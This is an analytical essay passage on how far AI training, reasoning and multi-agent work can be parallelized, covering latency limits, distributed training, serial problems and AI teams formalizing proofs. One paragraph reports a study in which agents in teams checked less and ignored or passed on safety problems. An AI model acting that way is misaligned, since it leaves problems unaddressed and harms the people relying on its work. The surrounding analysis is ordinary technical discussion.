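### The latency limit

Training has a deadline because a slow run produces an outdated model, and Epoch AI says runs rarely last more than six months. Each step also has a minimum duration, however many chips share it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100 chip. Sending results between chips also takes microseconds, so they allow 9 microseconds for the two together. These delays, which don't depend on the amount of data, are called latency.

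These two facts limit the size of a run. A model with N parameters, trained according to the Chinchilla rule, needs about 20N tokens, which takes 20N/B steps with batches of B tokens. A model with n blocks needs at least 4n multiplications in sequence per step, each taking time t. The total must fit within the deadline T:

(20N/B) × 4nt ≤ T

so the largest possible model has

N = TB / (80nt)

With a three-month deadline, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 blocks and 9 microseconds per multiplication, the largest model that can be trained has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A company with more chips could not train a larger model in the same time without changing the method.

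Models of ordinary size are far from this limit. The earlier example, with 140 million multiplications in sequence, could in principle finish in 21 minutes. But larger models need more steps, so each step has to be shorter to meet the same deadline. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) argues that when the largest developers have plenty of chips but a fixed deadline, their main constraint becomes the time that sequential steps take.

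Doubling the batch size quadruples the largest possible run, because compute grows with the square of N. Using the 17 million tokens that the OLMo measurements suggest instead of 4 million, with the same number of blocks, would raise the limit about eighteenfold. The calculation assumes that batch size and the number of blocks grow at roughly the same rate as models get larger. There is little research on how deep a large model needs to be, so this assumption could be wrong in either direction.

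Efficiency should start to fall well before a training run reaches the latency limit. To do a larger run in the same three months, a developer needs more chips. Each chip then gets a smaller piece of every multiplication and spends more of its time moving data. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, a cluster of H100s fell below 80% of a single chip's efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The older A100 did slightly better, at 3 × 10^28, because Nvidia had improved the H100's arithmetic more than its connections. A developer can go past this point by paying for more chips that each do less work, but adding chips doesn't overcome the latency limit.

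### How close the runs of 2026 are

The largest training run in Epoch AI's database is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. This is almost twice the estimate for Grok 4. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate, so there may be a larger run whose size isn't public.

The table shows when runs would reach each limit if training compute kept growing fivefold a year from September 2026.

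| Limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency falls, with the slower batch growth Epoch AI first assumed | 2 × 10^28 | 21 | 2028 |
| Efficiency falls, with the batch growth Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10^30 | 3,200 | 2031 |
| Latency limit, under Epoch AI's first assumptions | 2 × 10^31 | 21,000 | 2033 |

In 2024, Epoch AI expected runs to reach the first limit in around three years. Based on its own figures, a largest run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and growth of 4 to 5 times a year, it would take about four years. Growth has continued at about that rate, so the compute forecast still looks reasonable. The limit has probably moved because of the newer measurements of batch size and better hardware. GPT-6 Astra's chips are in systems that join 72 chips with fast links, compared with 8 in the simulated H100 systems.

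Today's data centers are also too small to reach even the first limit in three months. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 35% of its peak rate, it could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could do about 10^28. Lower-precision arithmetic might double both figures.

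Cost or data may stop growth first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated that the data available by 2030 would be enough for runs of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The need to do training steps in order therefore seems unlikely to limit the largest runs in the next year or two. It could matter a good deal in the 2030s, unless batch sizes keep growing or developers find shallower designs.

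If money and data did allow such runs, lower latency and faster connections between chips would help far more together than separately. In the simulations, reducing every latency tenfold delayed the drop in efficiency until 10^29 FLOP, and giving all chips NVLink-speed connections delayed it until 4 × 10^29. Doing both delayed it until 5 × 10^31.

### Training at several distant sites

When one site can't get enough electricity or chips, a developer may want to use several. Ordinary data parallelism works badly over long distances because the sites have to exchange gradients at every step. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange, use the average to update a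 shared model, and resume training from that model.

Suppose eight islands train a model with 70 billion parameters, each step takes 2 seconds, and the links between islands carry 100 gigabits a second. Exchanging gradients at 16-bit precision would take each island about 20 seconds. The chips would be idle about 90% of the time if the islands did this at every step, but only about 2% of the time if they did it every 500 steps.

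However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them is not quite the same as training one model. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that such methods had worked for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication, and that DiLoCo matched ordinary training with up to 8 copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo can beat ordinary training when there are few copies, but that for a fixed amount of compute the final model gets worse as the number of copies, or of steps between exchanges, increases.

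Larger models may lose less performance when training is split this way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo became more effective as models grew, and sometimes reached a lower loss than ordinary training. DiLoCo also works when only some of the islands take part in an exchange, which helps when connections are unreliable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model stay slightly different after each exchange, which keeps the chips busier. In its experiments, training results ranged from comparable to nearly identical to DiLoCo's, but letting the copies differ more can make training less stable.

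Nobody has published how much extra compute the largest models need when training is split among islands. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates this with a simulator, and finds that splitting a run adds very little unless there are many islands with little memory and slow links. That is encouraging for a company with a few large data centers, but the simulator extrapolates a long way from the models people have trained. With DiLoCo, each island still has to do its own steps in order, and using more islands to shorten that sequence eventually makes the model worse.

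### Why reinforcement learning splits differently

In reinforcement learning, a language model first produces the data it learns from. It makes many attempts at a set of tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026).

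This part is very easy to divide because the attempts don't depend on one another. Thousands of groups of chips can each work on a different attempt without exchanging anything until the end. The useful batch can also be very large. McCandlish and colleagues expected complex tasks to have larger noise scales, because luck affects the outcome and it's hard to tell which action led to the reward. OpenAI's Dota program trained in tens of thousands of simultaneous games.

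Attempts vary in length, so chips can be idle while the longest ones finish. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 attempts take ten minutes and the other 10 take twenty. If the update waits for all of them, most of the chips are idle for the second ten minutes. *Seer* (2025) reports that waiting for the last long attempts can take up nearly half of the generation time. Adding chips would let the model make more attempts, but it would do little to shorten the longest one, because the model writes each attempt one token after another.

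This matters more as developers train models on longer tasks. If some attempts take ten hours and every update waits for them, a three-month run has time for only about 216 updates. The same problem applied to Cotra's long-horizon estimate, in which each example could take a year at human speed.

*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that dropping the slow attempts, the simplest solution, can bias training toward short answers. The hardest problems often need the longest attempts, so the model could miss the lessons it most needs. *DARTS* (2026) describes two alternatives. One starts more attempts than the update needs, uses those that finish first, and saves the unfinished tasks to run together later. The other pauses long attempts and resumes them after the update, so different versions of the model write different parts of the same attempt.

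Developers can also let generation and updating run at the same time, which is called asynchronous training. The chips stay busy, but some of the data come from older versions of the model. In experiments for *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older data slowed early learning, most of all when attempts could be up to eight updates old. According to *Seer*, many developers still prefer to wait for every attempt to finish before updating the model, because training is more stable that way.

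*DORA* (2026) keeps several versions of the model running at once. Each long attempt finishes under the version that started it, while new attempts use the latest one. This avoids idle chips and attempts that mix versions, but the model still can't learn from a ten-hour attempt until it ends. By then the model may have been updated many times, so it would be learning from the mistakes of a much older version.

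## How far one chain of reasoning can be split

More chips may help a model finish a hard ten-hour task sooner, depending on how much of the reasoning it could do out of order. In the Sudoku example from Liu and colleagues, extra processors speed up work on many easy puzzles but not on one hard puzzle.

Sudoku is only an illustration. A solver with spare processors could try several guesses for a difficult blank at once. An ordinary puzzle also has 81 squares, whereas the theory behind the example is about how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

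### Inherently serial problems

The theory uses a class of problems called TC, for "threshold circuits". A problem belongs to TC if a network of simple logic gates can solve it with reasonable width and very little depth. The number of gates in a layer (the width) can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size N, such as N² or N³, and the number of layers (the depth) can grow no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of N. For an input of a million symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the network might need 20 layers, or 20² = 400, which is far fewer than a million. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC.

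Without the limit on width, almost nothing would count as serial, because a network could store the answer to every possible input. For 300-bit inputs, that would take 2^300 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The standard candidate for an inherently serial problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a diagram of logic gates, given its inputs. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some power of N. Theorists have shown how to translate any problem in P into such a diagram, so a shallow method for the circuit value problem would give a shallow method for everything in P.

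Liu and colleagues argue that many practical problems are inherently serial too, including physical simulation, planning a series of actions and answering mathematical questions. Their case for physics is good, because one can in principle build a computer from enough billiard balls and well-placed walls, so a general shortcut for predicting collisions would also be a shortcut for computing. Their case for mathematical questions is weaker. One can draw a school word problem as a graph like the one in the circuit problem, with each quantity depending on earlier ones. But most school problems take only a handful of steps, so serial depth probably isn't what makes them hard for a model.

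### Is TC smaller than P?

If TC and P were the same class, every problem in P would have a shallow solution, so none would be inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume, as most theorists do, that TC is smaller. AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in late 2026, but not whether TC equals P.

In *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* (November 2026), Blin, Couto and colleagues call it an open question whether the circuit value problem allows even a polynomial speedup, such as from a million steps to a thousand. A proof that TC equals P would have answered that, because it would give a far larger speedup. They also still state one result with the condition "unless P = NC", where NC is a class that is defined with slightly different gates but contains the same problems as TC.

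The new results mostly concern the total work a problem takes, which is a different matter from its depth:

- In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for a family of logic problems called k-SAT. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, the algorithm gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as planning the shortest tour of a list of cities.
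- In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that computing the "permanent" of a grid of numbers takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the grid's size.
- OpenAI then proved a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for multiplying two matrices. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that there is still no such proof for Boolean circuits, which are the kind that define TC.

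Even a solution to P versus NP, which was still open in early December, would not by itself show whether TC is smaller than P. But events in the autumn showed that a widely used assumption can fail. The theorist Scott Aaronson had been 97% confident that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered this to 95% after October's refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proofs about the permanent. The belief that TC is smaller than P deserves similar caution because it also rests largely on decades of failure to find shallow methods.

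### What one pass can do

A transformer produces each token in a single pass through its layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why theorists compare this pass to a circuit of fixed depth. The developer chooses the number of layers before training, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper.

A single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the part of TC in which depth doesn't grow at all. Suppose a solver is given a list of a thousand shuffles of five cups and has to work out where each cup ends up. It can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. A million shuffles take twenty rounds. This growth is slow enough to put the problem in TC, but theorists believe that no network of fixed depth and reasonable width can solve it for any number of shuffles.

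In practice, a model with 100 layers has enough depth for twenty rounds, if it learns to use its layers that way. Fixed depth is a much more serious limit when the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the problem. The same model can't work through 10,000 dependent steps in one pass unless it has learned a shortcut.

Extra depth can help even on tasks that nobody has proved to be serial. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid, in which a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network had roughly 128 times as many parameters.

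### Why writing out the steps helps

Writing out reasoning, which AI researchers call chain of thought, removes the fixed limit on depth. After each pass, the model adds the new token to its input and starts again from the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore do up to a million layers of computation in sequence.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that longer chains of thought let a transformer of fixed depth solve more kinds of problem. They also tested the theory on four arithmetic problems. On the three they considered inherently serial, transformers could compute the right answers only with chain of thought.

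A model can pass the result of its last layer back to its first only through the token it writes, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits. The model may therefore need many tokens to write down an intermediate result that its layers hold all at once. Running the same layers repeatedly before writing anything, as the Tiny Recursive Model does, adds depth without this limit.

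But more rounds don't always add useful depth. Diffusion models refine random noise into an image or a text over many successive steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the refining network has fixed depth, even unlimited steps leave the model within TC⁰. The theorem assumes that the network has learned its task well and that the space of possible outputs doesn't become more complex as the problem grows. It fits the observation that one diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

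Chain of thought makes a model more capable but slower. A transformer can process known tokens in parallel, which is why training on existing text splits well across chips. When it writes its own reasoning, however, it has to finish one pass through the network before it can start on the next token. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. Splitting each pass across more chips reduces that time only until the communication delays between chips outweigh the time saved.

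Developers can recover some of the lost time by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check all the guesses in one pass. This works well when the text is predictable, but it saves less time when the small model fails to predict the next step in the reasoning.

### Worst cases and approximate answers

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their argument. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method might still handle most cases in practice. A parallel method might also find an approximate answer that is good enough to use.

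Finding tightly connected groups in a social network is an example of the second. The k-core is the largest group in which everyone has at least k friends within the group. To find it, a program removes everyone with fewer than k friends, then everyone who now has fewer than k, and so on, possibly through a very long chain. Finding the exact answer is as hard to parallelize as the circuit value problem. But Blin and colleagues cite a proof that a parallel method can estimate the answer to within a factor slightly above 2. No parallel method can guarantee a factor below 2 unless TC equals P.

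The definition of "inherently serial" is also coarse. TC allows a width of N³, which for a million inputs means 10^18 gates, so a problem can count as parallel but be impossible to parallelize in practice. A problem could also lie outside TC even if a method always reduced its N steps to the square root of N, a very useful speedup that would cut a million steps to a thousand.

The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect that some reasoning can't be split, but it doesn't show how much reasoning in science or engineering is like this.

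### Many attempts at once

If a developer can't split a chain, it can still start many chains at the same time and keep the best result. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
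| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% |

Running a hundred attempts in parallel takes a hundred times the compute of one attempt but hardly more time. This helps with problems that a model solves occasionally, but much less with long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be right. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. With 200 steps, it succeeds about once in 1.4 billion. If a checker can test each step as soon as the model writes it, the model can retry only the steps that fail, and it needs about 111 single-step tries on average to complete the 100-step solution.

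The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model, which isn't true of real problems. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 167 programming problems. A single attempt was right 62.2% of the time. If every attempt at every problem had that chance of success, eight attempts would solve 99.96% of the problems. The actual figure was 77.8%, even though the researchers picked the best attempt using the same hidden tests they used for grading. All eight attempts failed on about 37 problems.

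A simple mix of easy and hard problems gives roughly this result. Suppose the model always solves 60% of the problems and has a 5.5% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. It still averages 62.2% on a single attempt, but with eight attempts it solves only about 75% of the problems at least once.

Programs and formal proofs are relatively easy to check. For other questions, developers often take a majority vote among the answers, which helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers the rest of the time. A perfect checker would almost certainly find the right answer among 100 attempts. A vote would choose it only about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt.

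### One longer chain or several shorter ones

Several experiments compare these two uses of the same compute. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 results from Aggarwal and Welleck, who varied how long a model reasoned about mathematics problems. Averaged over four problem sets, longer chains beat majority votes among shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. In another study, on PhD-level science questions, voting stopped helping, while longer chains kept improving until they filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

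The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over voting is especially clear when a model has to carry out a long series of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test with Google's Gemma 3 models. At each turn, the researchers took either one answer with written reasoning or a vote among answers without it, using about the same number of tokens. Voting improved the model only slightly because each answer skipped the necessary steps, and it didn't match even a larger model that wrote no reasoning, let alone the same model reasoning step by step.

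Gu and colleagues found the opposite in a different comparison. They let each model reason at full length and give an answer, then either started fresh attempts in parallel or showed the model its previous answer and asked it to try again. Fresh attempts did better on both mathematics and programming, across models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

They tested three explanations. Choosing the best answer from the sequential attempts in the same way narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the question left accuracy about the same, so longer inputs weren't the main cause either. The best explanation was that models explored less after seeing their earlier answers. One model gave 147 as its seventh answer to a problem whose correct answer is 735, then gave 147 again with nearly the same argument.

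This comparison held the number of answers equal, but not the compute. When the models could see all their earlier attempts, their reasoning shrank to under 2,000 tokens on average, so the sequential runs involved less reasoning. The finding shows that asking a model to try again is a poor way to get more serial reasoning from it. It doesn't show that serial reasoning has little value, because each parallel attempt was itself a long chain.

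*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that, with the same amount of compute, having a model build on its earlier attempts works better than parallel voting in three families of open models. Gu and colleagues also tested one of these families, Qwen3. The voting method in *The Sequential Edge* gives more weight to answers the model was more certain of, so some of the advantage may come from that weighting rather than from building on earlier attempts.

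These studies disagree mostly about what to do after a model has already reasoned at length. They give little reason to replace a chain of reasoning with a vote among answers produced without it. Once a chain has reached an answer, starting over may help more than reconsidering that answer, particularly if there is a way to check the results.

### The hundred-step argument

The brain is evidence that much thinking needs very little depth. The 100-step rule of thumb that Yudkowsky relies on comes from a 1982 argument by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. A person can recognise a face or understand a short sentence in about half a second, which at five milliseconds a step leaves time for about a hundred steps in a row. Computers of the time couldn't do these things even with millions of steps, so the brain must rely on width.

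A single pass through a large transformer is also roughly a hundred steps deep. The comparison is rough, because a layer and a neuron's response involve quite different amounts of computation, but it suggests that one pass could be deep enough for much of what people do at a glance.

But the brain can't replace depth with unlimited width. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* gives the example of a vision method that needs N² units for N cells in the eye. With a million cells, it would need 10^12 units, about ten times the paper's figure for the number of neurons in the brain. TC allows such a method, so the brain's limit on width is stricter than TC's.

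The hundred-step argument also applies only to what people do in about a second. At 200 steps a second, an hour of thought allows 720,000 steps in a row, and a mathematician may work on one proof for months. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second runs 10,000 layers a second. If a layer counts as one step, the model already runs a chain of steps about 50 times as fast as a brain does. AI systems doing research might therefore finish a long argument much sooner than people do, even if nobody can split it.

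The number of sequential steps a task takes also depends partly on what the solver has already learned. A strong chess player sees at a glance a threat that a beginner has to work out move by move, because the strong player did that work during years of study. Training a model on its own successful reasoning may have a similar effect. Prior learning helps least with problems unlike any the solver has met, which are common in research.

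## What happens when many AI agents share one project

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians have since wanted a version that a computer can check. To write one, they have to use a language such as Lean, whose software rejects any step that doesn't follow, and spell out every step that a human reader would skip. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year project to do this. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete version that a team of AI agents had written in 11 days.

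The team of dozens of agents proved about 30,300 theorems, 29,500 of which are used in the final proof, and generated 13 million lines of Lean and about 6 billion tokens. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, sometimes told them which parts to do first. But according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

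Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the software that solved the problem, the agents also duplicated work and lost track of which results depended on which. The failed attempts contributed only about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines.

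### A shared graph of theorems

Peng designed the software, a platform called Prove2Me, with colleagues at Columbia. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others can look up which pieces still need a proof.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that without such a graph, many agents editing the same files interfere with one another. Lean also rechecks everything that depends on a changed file, even when only a proof has changed and not its statement. Teams therefore add their changes through a single queue. This queue, which acts like the serial part in Amdahl's law, had become the bottleneck in earlier projects with many agents.

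Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement after publishing it. An agent can therefore use a theorem that no one has proved yet. Chen and colleagues give the example of a theorem that follows from three main lemmas. One agent proves that the lemmas imply the theorem, while three others each prove a lemma without downloading the theorem. When the last lemma is done, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

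This is a good example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. The same kind of agents had failed without it, so how many could usefully work together depended on the tools as well as the task.

Working separately led to duplicated work, though. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all the lines in those files are copies. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. These figures come from Claude's assessment of the proof, which Anthropic published. For a team in a hurry, proving a small lemma again may well be quicker than finding out who has already proved it.

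### From dozens of agents to a thousand

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a second run at Anthropic, with 1,000 agents. The table compares the two runs.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 (one lead and 999 helpers) |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
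| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| How agents shared work | Prove2Me | A code repository and a general-purpose database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional | None, apart from automatic reminders of the time left |
| Starting material | The goal, plus existing Lean libraries and parts of earlier human projects | 60 statements, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the September proof |

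Eleven days is 264 hours, so the November team was 9.2 times as fast. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the time as 30 hours, which would make the team 8.8 times as fast.) "Dozens" could mean about 25 to 100 agents, so the November team was 10 to 40 times as large. If nothing else had changed, the parallelization exponent λ would be between 0.6 and 0.96. Some forecasters assume 0.7, which is within that range.

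But almost everything else changed. The November team used a third as many tokens, so it would have finished three times as fast even at the same total writing speed. It also wrote about 70 million tokens an hour instead of 23 million, which accounts for the remaining factor of three in the speedup. So a team 10 to 40 times as large wrote only three times as fast, and some of that increase may be due to the newer model, which generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. If the larger team accounts for only this factor of three, λ would be 0.3 to 0.5.

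The token counts don't show why each agent wrote so much less per hour. Agents may have waited for Lean to check their files or for the lead to give them work.

The smaller number of tokens is easier to explain. The November agents started with the definitions and 59 correct milestones, while the September agents had to work out the intermediate statements themselves, and some of their first versions were false. The newer model was probably also better at writing proofs. A fair test of team size would use the same model and starting material and change only the number of agents.

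When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power, and someone had to stop or restart those runs. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent had its own virtual machine.

Other projects also suggest that the number of agents is a poor predictor of speed. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) translated a 500-page combinatorics textbook into about 130,000 lines of Lean within a week, at a cost of about $100,000. Chen and colleagues put the number of agents at 30,000. On Prove2Me, six agents produced 151,000 lines from a different textbook in 13 days, using consumer subscriptions worth about $400. The first project used 5,000 times as many agents but finished only about twice as fast as the second, which was of similar size. Chen and colleagues warn that these are case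 studies, with different books, models and ways of counting cost.

### Why a known proof is easy to divide

Agents can prove the theorems in a formal proof out of order, even though each theorem depends on earlier ones and an early mistake can ruin everything that builds on it. Suppose a proof is a chain of ten lemmas, each of which takes a day to prove from the one before. If the team already knows what all ten lemmas state, ten agents can prove them on the same day, each assuming the previous lemma.

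The September run did this on a large scale. Anthropic's timeline shows more than 10,000 theorems proved by the sixth day, while the main results near the top were still open. At 10 pm on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked a series of theorems as proved, ending with Fermat's.

Someone translating a published proof can nearly always assume each main lemma safely, because they already know it is true. Researchers running a series of experiments usually can't assume a result in advance, because each experiment could come out many ways.

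When an agent's assumption is wrong, Lean and the other agents limit the damage. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, they found that a statement in one branch was false as written. They corrected it and proved the whole branch within three hours. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

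Once a proof passes Lean's check, everyone can also use the result without reading the proof or trusting the agent that wrote it. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic (2026) observes that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another like tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but less well when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In a project organized as a graph of theorems, agents can mostly treat one another like tools.

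Even so, some of the work had to wait. On the ninth day, all sixteen steps of one part of the argument were in place, but they all depended on a single foundational result that had not yet been proved. Agents also discover many of the smaller lemmas only when they try to prove a larger one, so splitting the work takes several rounds.

The agents' most important advantage was that people had already found the proof. Buzzard writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, rather than the modern route his own project takes. Finding that argument had been much less parallel. After a reviewer exposed a gap in the first version, Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and succeeded with an approach he had discarded earlier.

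Another large project also had a known plan to follow. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents wrote it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. They found errors in the published arguments, mostly minor ones, so a known plan can still need corrections.

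Agents can also work in parallel on a problem that has no known proof. One example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI solved in September. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents searched in parallel for 88 hours to find the solution, which is about a hundred years of work for one agent, then took 17 more hours to formalize it. This is strong evidence that a very large team can find new mathematics within days. It doesn't show how much the size of the team helped, because 1,000 agents might have needed 880 hours or only 100.

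A public attempt on the P versus NP problem shows how hard it is to measure progress without a plan. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes the first twenty hours, in which 117 agents proved 457 lemmas that Lean accepted. About 97% of the theorems that agents proved in the Fermat project became part of the final proof, but nobody knows whether any of the P versus NP lemmas will be needed.

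### Teams compared with single agents

These projects have no comparison group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same total token budget. It tested 180 combinations of model, task and form of organization.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can look into different parts of a question separately, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning task based on Minecraft, where each action changes which materials are available for the next one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

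A fixed token budget helps explain the losses. Every message between agents uses tokens that a single agent could have used on the problem, and leaves out some of the information the sender had. If the task has no independent parts, teamwork has no benefit to offset these losses. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks.

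The study measured how well teams did on the same budget, not how much sooner they finished. A company that wants a result quickly might accept a team that uses five times the tokens to finish in half the time. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. But the losses on the Minecraft task are what we would expect from serial depth, and a better model would still have to take each action before using the result to plan.

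Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, argues that a single agent drifts off course on a long project because it has to remember the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current piece all at once. Cursor's teams of agents divide a project into a tree of smaller tasks, so the number of agents and the amount they can keep in mind together grow with the project.

How agents are organized can matter more than how much work they do. *Cursor Agent Swarms* compares an older and a newer way of running Cursor's agent teams, using the same model on the same software project.

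| | Older organization | Newer organization |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 68,000 | 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines in the finished program | 64,305 | 9,908 |

Both teams produced a working program. Agents in the older team built some things more than once, including three duplicate database packages. Both teams had roughly one conflict per change, so the newer team had fewer conflicts mainly because it made far fewer changes. The older team produced more but did worse, so the amount of output was a misleading way to compare them.

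Errors are another drawback of teamwork. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting them chat or criticize one another's work didn't reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety did help, as did having a coordinator write down the safety requirements for everyone.

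This matters less for formal proofs, because Lean checks every proof whether or not an agent takes responsibility for it. AI research has no equivalent check, so a training run with a wrong setting can still finish and give a plausible number. A hundred agents may then build on that result.

### The records of the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is the best-documented case of many people improving one piece of AI research. METR analysed its history from May 2024 to March 2026, during which 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

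Progress became much harder. The first 20 records brought the training time down to about 3 minutes by January 2025, with each cutting it by about 13% on average. The next 57 cut it by about 1.3% each. At first the time halved about every two months, but the last halving took over a year, even though people were setting records more often.

The history contains only ideas that worked, so nobody can tell how many failures came before a record or how much compute those failures used. It also doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from people duplicating one another's work.

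METR also classified the records by where the ideas came from. The speedups multiply to about 31, apart from rounding.

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented during the speedrun | 1.6 | 14% |

More than half of the progress came from applying things that others had already built. An analyst classified the records with help from an AI model, and other people might classify some of them differently.

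### Could people have found the improvements in any order?

If the improvements were independent, 77 teams could in principle have found them all at once. Some probably were independent. Most of the first 20 records updated the code with techniques other developers had already published. Separate people could have tested many of these in the first week, although they would still have had to combine them and adjust the settings.

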